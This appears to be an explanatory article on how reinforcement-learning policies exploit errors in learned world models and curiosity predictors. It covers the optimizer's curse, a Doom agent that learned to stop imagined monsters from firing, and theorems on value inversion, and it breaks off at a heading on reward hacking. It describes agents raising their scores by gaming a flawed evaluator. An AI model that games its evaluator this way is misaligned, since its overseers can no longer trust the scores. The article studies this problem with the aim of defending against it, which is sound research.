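# How policies exploit learned world models and curiosity predictors

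## Policies, world models and prediction errors: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Today the part that learns is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs score well on some measure. Some agents contain two such networks trained side by side, a policy that chooses the actions and a predictor that learns what those actions lead to.

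The policy and the predictor have different objectives, and the policy can sometimes raise its own score by moving to states where the predictor is wrong. This is an unwanted side effect in model-based reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on the predictor's forecasts. In curiosity-driven learning it is intended, because the agent's reward is the size of the predictor's errors, but it becomes a problem when those errors come from unpredictable noise.

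### A robot crossing a room

A small wheeled robot has to reach a door on the far side of a room, with a table in the way. The floor is divided into squares. The state describes the situation at a given moment, here the square the robot is on. An action is one move forward, back, left or right. After each action, the environment (the room) returns a new state and a numerical reward, which is 1 when the robot reaches the door and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action or, more often, into a probability for each action. Running the policy for a while produces a rollout, a sequence of states and actions. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, the distribution of starting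 states, the reward function and a discount factor.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The score of a rollout, its return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Suppose the short way round the table takes 15 steps and the long way takes 17. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out exactly this case: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84 after 17. The short way wins, narrowly. At γ = 0.5 the same reward, 15 steps off, is worth about 0.00003, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so nothing favours one move over another until the robot stands next to the door.

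The discount factor γ determines how far ahead rewards still contribute substantially to the return. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon. This is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at γ = 0.95. Murphy illustrates this by supposing that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, so it lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. For a robot that acts every tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about two seconds.

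This is only a rule of thumb, since at γ = 0.99 about 37% of the total weight still lies beyond step 100. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps until the share of weight still to come is no larger than a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 5% at γ = 0.99 gives 299 steps. The horizon matters because it is the number of steps over which small prediction errors can add up.

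A common way to improve the policy, described by Levine and colleagues, is to collect rollouts, compare the return that followed each action with an average return, and make the actions that did better than average more probable. This method doesn't require the agent to understand the room, but it does require many rollouts. On a real robot, each rollout takes time and may damage the furniture.

### What a world model is and how a policy trains inside one

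A world model is a learned substitute for the environment. Given the current state and an action, it predicts the next state and often the reward. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence on actions among the properties that separate a world model from a generic predictor. From the same starting point, the model must predict different futures for "turn left" and "turn right". *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists a world model as an optional component, and algorithms without one are called "model-free".

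Fitting a world model is ordinary supervised learning. The agent records transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the state s′ that actually followed. The model M makes its prediction M(s, a), and training adjusts the network to shrink the average squared error

‖M(s, a) − s′‖²

over the recorded transitions. If the robot drives forward from the 2.0 metre mark and ends up at 2.3 metres, while the model predicted 2.5, the error is 0.2 and its square 0.04. Many models return a probability distribution over next states instead of a single guess. Training then minimises the average of −log M(s′ | s, a), which is large whenever the model gave a low probability to what really happened. The two losses are closer than they look: as Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the probabilistic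 loss reduces to the familiar squared error when the distributions are Gaussians with equal spread in every direction.

This loss is an average over the transitions in the data, so a model can reach a very low loss and still be badly wrong about squares that the robot never visited. It is also computed one step at a time.

The policy, however, needs many steps. To train it inside the model, the program takes a starting state from the recorded data and lets the policy pick an action. The model predicts the next state and reward, the policy picks another action from that state, and so on for a set number of steps. The program then adds up the discounted predicted rewards and adjusts the policy as it would after a real rollout. Every prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction, so errors can compound. A model that overshoots by one centimetre per step, always in the same direction,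 is off by 15 centimetres by the time the robot reaches the door.

Training inside a model is attractive because, once the model exists, thousands of imagined crossings take seconds and damage nothing. Dyna, an early design from 1990, trains the policy on both real and imagined data, while other systems use imagined rollouts alone. Some systems don't train a policy and instead search the model for a sequence of actions with high predicted return, carry out the first action, and search again from the resulting state. Because this search favors high predicted return, as policy training does, it can also exploit the model's mistakes.

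### Two pairs of objectives

Curiosity-driven learning uses a similar predictor to encourage exploration. In many tasks reward is rare. A robot that moves at random in a large building may never find the door, and if every rollout returns zero, the policy has nothing to improve on. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes itself. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses the predictor's squared error multiplied by a scaling factor, written here as c. The policy gets more reward where the predictor's error is larger, so the agent moves towards what it has not yet learned to predict.

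In the table, r̂ stands for predicted reward and e for intrinsic reward.

| | Model-based learning | Error-based curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor minimises | the average of ‖M(s, a) − s′‖² over real transitions | the average of ½‖M(s, a) − s′‖² over real transitions |
| The policy maximises | the average of r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … over rollouts inside M | the average of e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + … over real rollouts, where e = (c/2)‖M(s, a) − s′‖² |

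(Pathak and colleagues write the policy's sum without discounting, and they measure the error on learned features of the image instead of raw pixels. Neither detail changes the comparison.)

Start with the model-based column. Write J(π, M) for the return that a policy π achieves on average inside the model, and J(π, env) for what it achieves in the real environment. Then, trivially,

J(π, M) = J(π, env) + [J(π, M) − J(π, env)].

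Training pushes up the left-hand side. It can do this by improving the real return or by enlarging the bracket, the amount by which the model overestimates that return. The two networks work against each other only in the bracket.

Suppose the robot has never bumped into the table, and the model wrongly predicts that it can drive straight through in 11 steps. The predicted return is 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90, against 0.86 for the best real route, so training will favour the route through the table. If the model instead wrongly predicts that the robot will get stuck on the rug, the error lowers the predicted return. The policy then avoids the rug rather than exploiting the error, though the robot may miss a good shortcut. An error about the colour of the curtains doesn't affect the predicted return.

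So the objectives can in principle be reconciled. Rajeswaran and colleagues treat model-based learning as a game between two players, and a general-sum one, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. They consider a pair in which the model's loss on the policy's own real data is at most ε₁ and no other policy would score more than ε₂ better inside the model. For such a pair they prove that the policy's real return falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

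ε₂ + √ε₁/(1 − γ)² + D/(1 − γ).

The first two terms shrink with more computation and data if the networks are large enough, although the squared horizon is a large multiplier (10,000 at γ = 0.99). D is harder to reduce. It measures the difference between the states the best policy would visit in reality and those it would visit according to the model. Because the model learned from the current policy's data, it may be wrong about routes that policy never takes. If it wrongly predicts that a good route is bad, that route will stay untried.

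The objectives in the curiosity column cannot be reconciled in this way, because the predictor minimises the same squared error that the policy, after rescaling, maximises. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, writes of a 1990 curiosity system with predictor M and policy network C: "The loss of M is the gain of C." The conflict is deliberate, because a policy that seeks out errors gathers the data from which the predictor can learn. As the predictor improves in one place, the reward there shrinks and the policy moves on. If the task also provides a reward, the policy maximises the sum of the two and the opposition is only partial, though in the cases Pathak and colleagues had in mind the task's reward is zero nearly all the time.

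In biology, policing is a mechanism that removes or reduces what part of a group gains by acting against the whole, as when honeybee workers eat other workers' eggs. The word might also describe the restraints researchers place on policies, because these are meant to remove what a policy gains from the predictor's errors at the expense of the agent's actual task.

### Online and offline learning

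How long a model's error lasts depends on whether the model receives new data. In online learning, the agent keeps acting in the real environment while it trains. The robot heads for the table and hits it, the collision enters the data, and the next round of fitting corrects the error the policy was exploiting. Online agents often also keep old transitions in a replay buffer, so that the model does not forget one part of the room while it learns another.

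Offline learning removes this correction. Levine and colleagues define it as learning from a fixed dataset that another policy, the behaviour policy, collected beforehand. The learned policy does not interact with the environment until training is over. Researchers accept this limitation because fresh data is expensive in robotics, education and healthcare, and because an untrained policy can hurt people in healthcare and driving. But if the dataset contains no collisions with the table, the model has no evidence that the table is solid, and more training will not provide any. Murphy therefore considers a wrong model a particularly severe problem in the offline case.

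Even when prediction errors are a severe problem, a policy can still learn well from a world model if the dataset is broad enough. The fourth version of Dreamer, a series of agents that train on imagined rollouts, learned its world model from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. Its policy first imitated the recorded players, then improved by training only inside the model. Murphy credits the result to an expressive model and to the size and diversity of the data, which made the model accurate enough to train on without further real experience.

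Curiosity belongs to the online setting almost by definition, since its purpose is to decide which data to collect next.

### Uncertainty that data removes, and uncertainty that it does not

A prediction can fail because the model has seen too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. The model's uncertainty about the table is epistemic, because a few collisions would remove it. If a draught also leaves a window open or shut with equal probability each time the robot looks, the model's uncertainty about the window is aleatoric. After a thousand observations, the model will have learned that the odds are even, but it still won't predict the next observation better than chance.

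The probabilistic loss from earlier splits neatly along this line. If p is the true distribution of next states and q the model's, then

average of −log q = entropy of p + divergence of q from p.

The entropy, which is the aleatoric part of the loss, measures how random the environment is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model is from the truth. Learning can remove this part, which reaches zero when the model is exactly right. Suppose the model has mostly seen the window open and gives that outcome a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is about 1.20, of which 0.69 is entropy and 0.51 is divergence. With more data, the loss falls to 0.69 but no lower.

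An agent whose intrinsic reward is −log q would keep receiving that 0.69 every time it looked at the window, even with nothing left to learn. In model-based learning, the epistemic part is the main concern, because a model with little data about a region can easily overrate it. The raw error does not separate the two parts, and an imagined rollout has no real outcome from which to compute an error. Many methods therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty separately, for instance by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ.

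The division is less clean in practice than the formula suggests. Schmidhuber mentions that errors can also persist because of the predictor's computational limits. A network too small for its environment will keep mispredicting perfectly regular events however much data it receives, and a curiosity agent cannot distinguish those events from noise.

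## How a policy comes to exploit a learned world model

### The training loop

Model-based training usually runs in a loop. The basic version, which *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) calls "vanilla", works in outline as follows.

1. Collect data. Run the current policy in the real environment and add the transitions to the dataset.
2. Fit the model. Train the world model on everything collected so far, until its error on a held-out part of the data stops falling.
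3. Improve the policy. Generate rollouts inside the model, adjust the policy to raise their predicted return, and repeat until the predicted return stops rising.
4. Deploy. Run the new policy in the real environment. If it does well enough, stop. Otherwise its rollouts become the data for the next round.

The policy trains mostly on imagined experience. In Kurutach and colleagues' chosen implementation, each round starts with 3,000 new real steps for most of their simulated robots, and each policy update then uses 50,000 imagined steps.

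Exploitation begins at step 3. The training algorithm uses only the predicted return, with no separate measure of the model's overestimate. As with the table and the rug, updates move the policy towards errors that raise the prediction and away from errors that lower it. Over many updates, the policy therefore accumulates errors that raise its predicted return, even if the model overestimates and underestimates equally often. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes model exploitation in the same way, with the optimisation finding states where the model is "erroneously optimistic".

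### Choosing among a hundred plans

The effect doesn't depend on neural networks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate will on average get less value than they estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

The alternative with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best alternative. The best alternative's estimate is right on average, and no alternative has a higher real value. So, on average, the chosen alternative's estimate must be at least as high as its real value. In practice it is higher whenever the errors are large enough to influence the choice.

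A plan can fall short of its estimated value and still be the best one available. But estimation errors can lead to much worse choices when the model's estimates are far more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose a planner has to pick one of a hundred plans for getting a robot across a large building. Ninety of them follow corridors the robot has used many times. Each has a true value of 1, and the model's estimate of it has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten go through rooms the robot has hardly entered. They are dead ends with a true value of 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 3. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

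How good will the best corridor plan look? Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a handy formula for the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. On average it is about

(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴,

which comes to 2.47 for n = 90. The best corridor plan will therefore look worth about 1 + 2.47 × 0.1 ≈ 1.25. The largest of ten draws averages 1.54, so the best dead end will look worth about 0 + 1.54 × 3 ≈ 4.6. The planner sends the robot into a dead end.

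This is not a rare accident. At least one dead end will look better than 1.25 about 98% of the time. A planner that ignored the model and picked a plan at random would get 0.9 on average, whereas the one that trusts the highest estimate gets about 0.02. With only one dead end on the list, the mistake would happen about a third of the time, so the damage depends on how many badly known plans the search covers as well as on how badly the model knows them. A policy in training effectively searches far more than a hundred plans. (Similar policies share many of the same errors, however, so the number of independent chances to go wrong is smaller than the number of policies.)

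Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks every estimate towards the prior mean, and shrinks noisier estimates more. With a normal prior that has the mean and spread of the hundred true values, 0.9 and 0.3, the dead end's estimate shrinks from 4.6 to about 0.94 and the corridor's only from 1.25 to about 1.2, so the planner takes the corridor. But the calculation requires the typical size of the error in each estimate, 0.1 for the corridor and 3 for the dead end. A planner that has only the estimates cannot do it, and the size of the model's errors is hardest to determine where data is scarce.

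### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Step 2 of the loop tests the model on data it was not trained on, which is the right precaution for ordinary supervised learning. In the building, however, the robot's recorded transitions come almost entirely from the corridors. If the engineers hold back a third of them for testing, they will measure a typical error of 0.1, which is correct for the corridors but gives almost no information about the ten rooms.

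Kurutach and colleagues note that supervised learning can guarantee good predictions on states drawn from the same distribution as the data, but policy optimisation steers towards areas where data is scarce and the model is inaccurate. The old policy produced both the training and test data, while the states that matter are those the new policy will produce, which are unavailable until deployment. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) identifies the same problem in batch methods, which fit a model once to a fixed set of exploration data. Such a method can find a model with low training error and still fail to produce a good policy, because the states at test time differ from those in training.

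The test has a second weakness, which would remain even if the data covered the whole building. Like the training loss, it averages one-step errors over all transitions, but a policy's return may depend on only a few of them. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the likelihood a model assigns to the next step does not always correlate with the performance of an agent that uses the model. A model may be accurate over most of the state space but too inaccurate in the small part the task depends on. A generally poor model may also be good enough for one particular task. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even a model with low error can rank two policies in the wrong order.

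Physical contact can turn a small model error into a large one. Ibarz and colleagues note that predicted and real motion can diverge quickly after contact, even when the model is accurate for a single step. An error of a millimetre can determine whether a gripper touches the handle of a mug, and therefore how the gripper and mug move afterwards.

Training the model on its accuracy over several steps, with a multi-step loss, might catch such cases, but the evidence is mixed. Ibarz and colleagues list multi-step losses among the measures that worked on their robots, along with shorter horizons and frequent replanning. Kurutach and colleagues found that a multi-step loss did not significantly improve the policies they trained.

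### Why plain model-based training was unstable

Kurutach and colleagues tested the plain loop on simulated bodies of increasing difficulty, from a swimmer with a few joints to a humanoid. They report that the loop can work on low-dimensional tasks with simple dynamics but was highly unstable on harder ones. Their experiments distinguish two causes of this instability.

One cause is numerical. The plain version adjusts the policy by backpropagation through time, which differentiates the predicted return through the whole chain of model predictions. Over a long rollout this multiplies many derivatives together, and the product tends to explode or vanish. The method also relies on the model's derivatives matching those of the real dynamics, though the model is trained only to predict states. Trust-region policy optimisation instead uses the model only as a simulator and limits how far each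 update may change the policy. Switching to it made training more stable and the final policies much better.

Exploitation, the other cause, remained after trust-region updates fixed the numerical problem. With these updates and a single model, the swimmer's predicted return rose during the policy-improvement step while its real return fell.

Standard defences against overfitting do not fully prevent a policy from exploiting its learned model. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training data, and cross-validation both help a model predict new samples from the old distribution. The researchers already used a measure of this sort, stopping the model's training when its validation error levelled off. They also considered early stopping for the policy, which means setting some starting states aside and ending the round when the predicted return from those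 states stops improving. They found that this helped only in part, because the same learned model still evaluates the policy, and it "tends to make consistent mistakes". If the model predicts that the robot can drive through the table, it will predict the same from the reserved starting squares, so the check would pass a policy that had learned only to hit the table.

The check relies on a single model. To address this, Kurutach and colleagues trained and tested the policy on an ensemble, a set of models fitted to the same data from different starting points.

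### A policy that stopped the monsters from firing

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, where they trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game. They used a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform built on Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stay where it is. Its return is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the agent survives more than 750 time steps on average over 100 consecutive rollouts.

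The agent has three parts. A compressor turns each image into a code of 64 numbers. The world model, M, is a recurrent network that carries a memory, its hidden state, from one step to the next. M uses the current code, the action and the hidden state to predict a probability distribution over the next code and the probability that the agent dies. The policy, C, is a linear function of the code and the hidden state. It has 1,088 adjustable numbers, compared with about 1.7 million in M.

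A random policy supplied all the training data, 10,000 rollouts in the real game. After the compressor and then M had been fitted, an evolution strategy trained C without using the real game again. It tries 64 variants of C, scores each on 16 imagined rollouts, and generates the next batch from the variants that did well. This process uses no derivatives of M, which shows that a small policy can exploit a learned model without gradients through it.

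M reproduced the game fairly well. According to a longer version of the paper, it learned to stop the agent at the side walls, keep several fireballs moving along their paths, and detect when one had killed the agent. It did not track the number of monsters exactly.

In early experiments, C found a way to win without dodging fireballs. In some rollouts, it moved in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, C moved in a way that extinguished it, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute such policies to C visiting states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

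Ha and Schmidhuber also note that, in this design, C could read M's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. The imagined game has no other underlying state, so whether a monster is about to fire depends on a pattern of numbers in M's hidden state. C received those numbers as input, and its actions changed them at the next step, so it could learn which movements push the hidden state towards patterns that produce no fireballs. When the same policy plays the real game, its movements still alter M's hidden state, but the fireballs now come from the game's own program, which is unaffected by that state.

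A policy could also, at least in principle, exploit the rule for ending an imagined game. The program counted the agent as dead only when M's predicted probability of death exceeded 50%, because this proved more stable than drawing the outcome at random. A policy could therefore survive indefinitely in states where M predicted a 40% chance of dying at every step.

### Temperature as a restraint

Ha and Schmidhuber made M noisier so that it would be harder to exploit. M describes the next code as a mixture of five bell curves, so it can represent distinct possibilities, such as a monster firing or not firing. To produce the next frame, the program draws from this mixture, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises each curve's weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each curve also widens as the temperature rises.

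Suppose M assigns a probability of 10% to "fires" and 90% to "holds fire". At τ = 1 the monster fires 10% of the time. At τ = 1.15 it fires about 13% of the time, and at τ = 0.5 about 1.2%. At τ = 0.1 the chance drops to roughly three in ten billion.

The researchers trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 rollouts of the real game. The figures are average survival times in steps, with standard deviations.

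| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

In the first row, at τ = 0.10, the policy survives for nearly the full 2,100 steps in the model but does slightly worse than random play in the real game (193 against 210, a small gap relative to the spread of the scores). Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at this temperature the imagined monsters fail to shoot whatever the agent does. M stays in its most probable mode and never switches to the one in which fireballs form, a failure known as mode collapse. Any policy would score almost perfectly in the model, so C had no exploit to discover and no reason to learn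 to dodge. The policy that extinguished fireballs is a different case, because there the monsters could fire and C's movements prevented it. Both failures produce a high predicted return and a low real one, but only the second involves a policy that has searched out the model's errors.

Higher temperatures worked against both problems. More randomness lets the monsters fire again. It also disrupts any trick that needs M to respond in one particular way to an exact sequence of moves, but dodging still works when fireballs fly a little unpredictably. At τ = 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, where the policy scored 1092, above both the threshold of 750 and the 820 of the best entry then on the public leaderboard.

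Raising τ to 1.30 lowered the real score to 753, although the policy also played more safely and its results varied much less. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that at still higher temperatures, the imagined game becomes too difficult for the agent to learn anything. Raising the temperature also represents M's lack of knowledge as randomness in the game, and adds as much noise where M is accurate as where it is wrong.

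The researchers could not have chosen the best temperature, 1.15, from the scores in the model, which if anything made 0.10 look best. They could rank the five temperatures only because they could run all five policies in the real game. That is easy with a video game, but with a robot or a patient it may be the experiment that the world model was supposed to replace.

### What new real data corrects

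The Doom agent went through the loop of data collection and training once. Ha and Schmidhuber thought one round was enough for a simple task, where random play reaches most of the relevant situations, but expected harder tasks to need more. Each new round can correct the errors that the policy has just exploited, as the collision with the table did. For this reason, Ibarz and colleagues recommend interleaving data collection and model fitting when broad data is not available from the start.

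*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of this procedure with a guarantee that fitting once to a fixed batch of data lacks. The method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), adds data from each learned policy to the pool and refits the model. The guarantee is that either DAgger finds a good policy, or no model of the chosen type can achieve a low error on the combined data, in which case the designer needs a more flexible type of model.

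The same paper stresses the need for an even balance between data from the learned policies and data from broader exploration. If the policies' rollouts dominate the dataset, the model can fit them at the expense of everything else. It then becomes accurate along the routes the robot already takes but may stay wrong about better ones.

Guarding too strictly against exploitation can also harm training. In one test, Kurutach and colleagues used the policy's real performance, information that an agent would not normally have, to decide when to end each round of policy improvement. They found this rule over-cautious because it left too little room for exploration, which resulted in a poorly trained model. A policy that is somewhat wrong about the world collects data that a more careful policy would miss. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest going further and rewarding the agent for encountering states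 in the real environment that the world model predicts badly, a form of curiosity-driven learning.

Offline learning stops before any of this can happen. Its loop has only steps 2 and 3, so the policy is first tested when it is deployed. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a maze whose imagined route reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. One real attempt would expose the mistake, but data that expose such mistakes can be hard to get, as with near-accidents on the road.

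Bhamidipaty and colleagues tried to replace the missing data with human judgement. A person compared two imagined rollouts and picked the more physically realistic one, and the model was then trained to assign that rollout a higher probability than the other. The question has to be about realism, because someone asked which rollout does the task better may well prefer the one that goes through the wall. By concentrating the comparisons where the model was most uncertain, they raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10 × 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2% with 1,600 labels.

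This is promising, but the labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics, and the result is about the model's accuracy rather than the return of a policy trained in it. Each comparison also provides little information. When the researchers trained models from scratch without choosing the comparisons carefully, they needed around a million labels to get about the same error as with a thousand real transitions.

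### A system in which the gap was small

Some agents optimise against a learned model without ending up with inflated predictions. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) checked for exploitation by comparing predicted with actual returns. Their system uses a trained policy to propose five short action sequences, improves each by one step of gradient ascent through the world model, and carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again from the actual next state. The differences between predicted and actual returns were quite small, and Spieler and Behnke conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model.

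The measurement covers one task, Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The conditions also favoured a small gap. The agent looked only 15 steps ahead, so errors had little time to compound, and it replanned at every step, which discarded the consequences of a bad prediction before they could build up. The model also received new real data throughout training, a source of correction that offline learning lacks. Spieler and Behnke credit the short horizon and the replanning for the small gap, and they caution that models of other environments may be less accurate. A small gap also does not mean a good policy, since this version of the agent averaged 147 out of a possible 1,000 points on Acrobot Swingup.

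Their other results look less favourable. On Dog Run, a much harder task with a simulated four-legged body, they found that TD-MPC2 overestimated future return early in training and underestimated it by the end. TD-MPC2 is an existing planning system on which they had built another version of their method. When they gave their own planner a longer horizon or more rounds of optimisation, its real performance fell in some environments, which they think may be because the model was inaccurate.

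## When exploitation is unavoidable: definitions and theorems

### Exploitation as a wrong ranking

An error in predicted return is harmless if it is the same for every policy. If a world model overestimates each policy by 50 points, the policy with the highest predicted return is still the best. Training goes wrong when the errors differ between policies enough to change how they rank.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on this point. Take two transition models, meaning two rules that give the probability of each next state after each action. Keep the rewards, starting states and discount factor the same, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average return of a policy π under each. The two models are exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

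J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π).

The paper's term for such a reversal is a value inversion. Usually the first model is the real environment and the second is the learned one. In the robot example, the short way round the table has a return of 0.86 both in reality and in the learned model, while driving at the table has a real return of 0 and a predicted return of 0.90.

The definition describes a possibility, so two models can be exploitable even if no training run ever reaches the inverted pair. It is also symmetric, so it covers both a model that overrates a bad route and one that underrates a good route, although in the second case the policy misses an opportunity without exploiting anything.

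### The simulation lemma

Older theory bounds the size of the errors instead. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced to study exploration. It needs a measure of how wrong the model is. For one state and action, the total variation distance is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If the robot really moves forward 95% of the time and slips 5% of the time, while the model has 94% and 6%, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, the lemma guarantees for every policy that

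|J₁(π) − J₂(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is squared because a wrong transition can happen at any step and then affect the rewards at all later steps. Errors in predicted reward don't spread to later steps, so they add a term that is only linear in the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats reward errors as the less severe problem.

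At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the bound is 99. This is almost useless, because no return can exceed 100. At δ = 0.02 it is 198, which rules out nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at every step. After enough steps, the misplaced shares add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions of states. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. With h for the effective horizon, this gives

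|J₁(π) − J₂(π)| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

For the same two cases, the new bound is about 50 and 66. Lobel and Parr construct a pair of models that reaches this bound exactly, so no better bound of this kind exists. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how a simulator is trained, for instance as a minimax game.

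The lemma also implies that the policy that looks best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound, since the model may overestimate the first and underestimate the second, each by up to the bound.

A model can satisfy a bound on the size of its errors but fail a test of how it ranks policies, or the reverse. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, show that the error in the predicted difference between two policies' returns equals the difference between the model's errors on each policy. Any error common to both policies cancels, so a model with large errors may still rank them correctly. But when two policies have close real returns, such as 10.00 and 10.01, even tiny errors may reverse their order.

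With a finite list of plans, a sufficiently accurate model cannot reverse the order of any two plans with unequal real returns. For example, if the smallest difference between unequal real returns is 0.5, a model whose predicted returns are never off by more than 0.2 is accurate enough. Inversions are hard to exclude for policies that output probabilities, because each policy has neighbours whose returns are arbitrarily close to its own.

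### Why two different models must disagree somewhere

A model is trivial if every policy gets the same return in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The main theorem is that if two models are not equivalent and neither is trivial, every policy set that contains an open subset contains an inversion. A subset is open if, for each policy in it, it also includes every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities.

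The reasoning is simplest for a robot that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose one plan is best in both the real environment and the model, worth 1 in each, and another is worst in both, worth 0. (If the best or worst plan differed between them, that would already be an inversion.) A third plan is worth 0.4 in reality and 0.6 in the model. A policy that tosses a fair coin and follows the best plan on heads and the worst on tails is worth 0.5 in both, so it is better than the third plan in reality but worse in the model.

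Most policies cannot remember an earlier coin toss and use the same action probabilities whenever they are in the same state. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a hallway. An agent that tosses a coin once walks steadily left or steadily right, whereas an agent that tosses one at every step wanders. The coin argument therefore fails for memoryless policies, and the proof requires geometry.

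Suppose the robot makes two decisions, at junctions A and B. Its policy consists of the probability of turning left at each junction, so every policy is a point in a square. At the point P, raising the first probability by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the real return, and raising the second by 0.01 adds 0.01. In the model, the same changes add 0.01 and 0.03 to the predicted return, respectively.

```
probability of
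left at B
  |
  |          M   steepest rise in the model
  |         /
  |        /
  |       /      . R   steepest rise in reality
  |      /   . '
  |     / . '
  |    P
  |     \
  |      \
  |       S   better in reality, worse in the model
  |
  +------------------------------ probability of left at A
```

Moving from P to S raises the first probability by 0.01 and lowers the second by 0.02. The real return changes by 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01 and the predicted return by 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05, so P and S form an inversion. A step like this exists whenever the two arrows point in different directions. If they point in exactly opposite directions, a step along either arrow produces an inversion.

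If there is no inversion, the two models' arrows must point the same way throughout the open subset. The harder half of the proof shows that the models must then be equivalent. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's return is one polynomial in the action probabilities divided by another. Because returns have this form, arrows that line up throughout one small region line up everywhere. In the first model, a path of constant return connects any two policies with equal return. Since the arrows line up, the return in the second model is also constant along that path. The second return is therefore an increasing function of the first, so the two models rank all policies identically.

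Restricting the policies to sensible ones doesn't rule out inversions. The set of policies within any positive margin of the best possible return contains an open subset, and so does the set of policies that choose one action in each state with a probability of at least 0.999. Both sets therefore contain inversions for every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of models.

Restricting the set of policies narrowly enough can prevent inversions, as an example in the same paper shows. The environment has three states and two actions, and each policy is set by a single number θ, the probability of taking the first action in every state. The second model mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% uniform noise. Returns rise with θ in both models, so this family of policies contains no inversion. The full set of policies is three-dimensional, with one free number per state. The restricted family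 is a line in that space, so it contains no open subset of it.

### The relation to reward hacking

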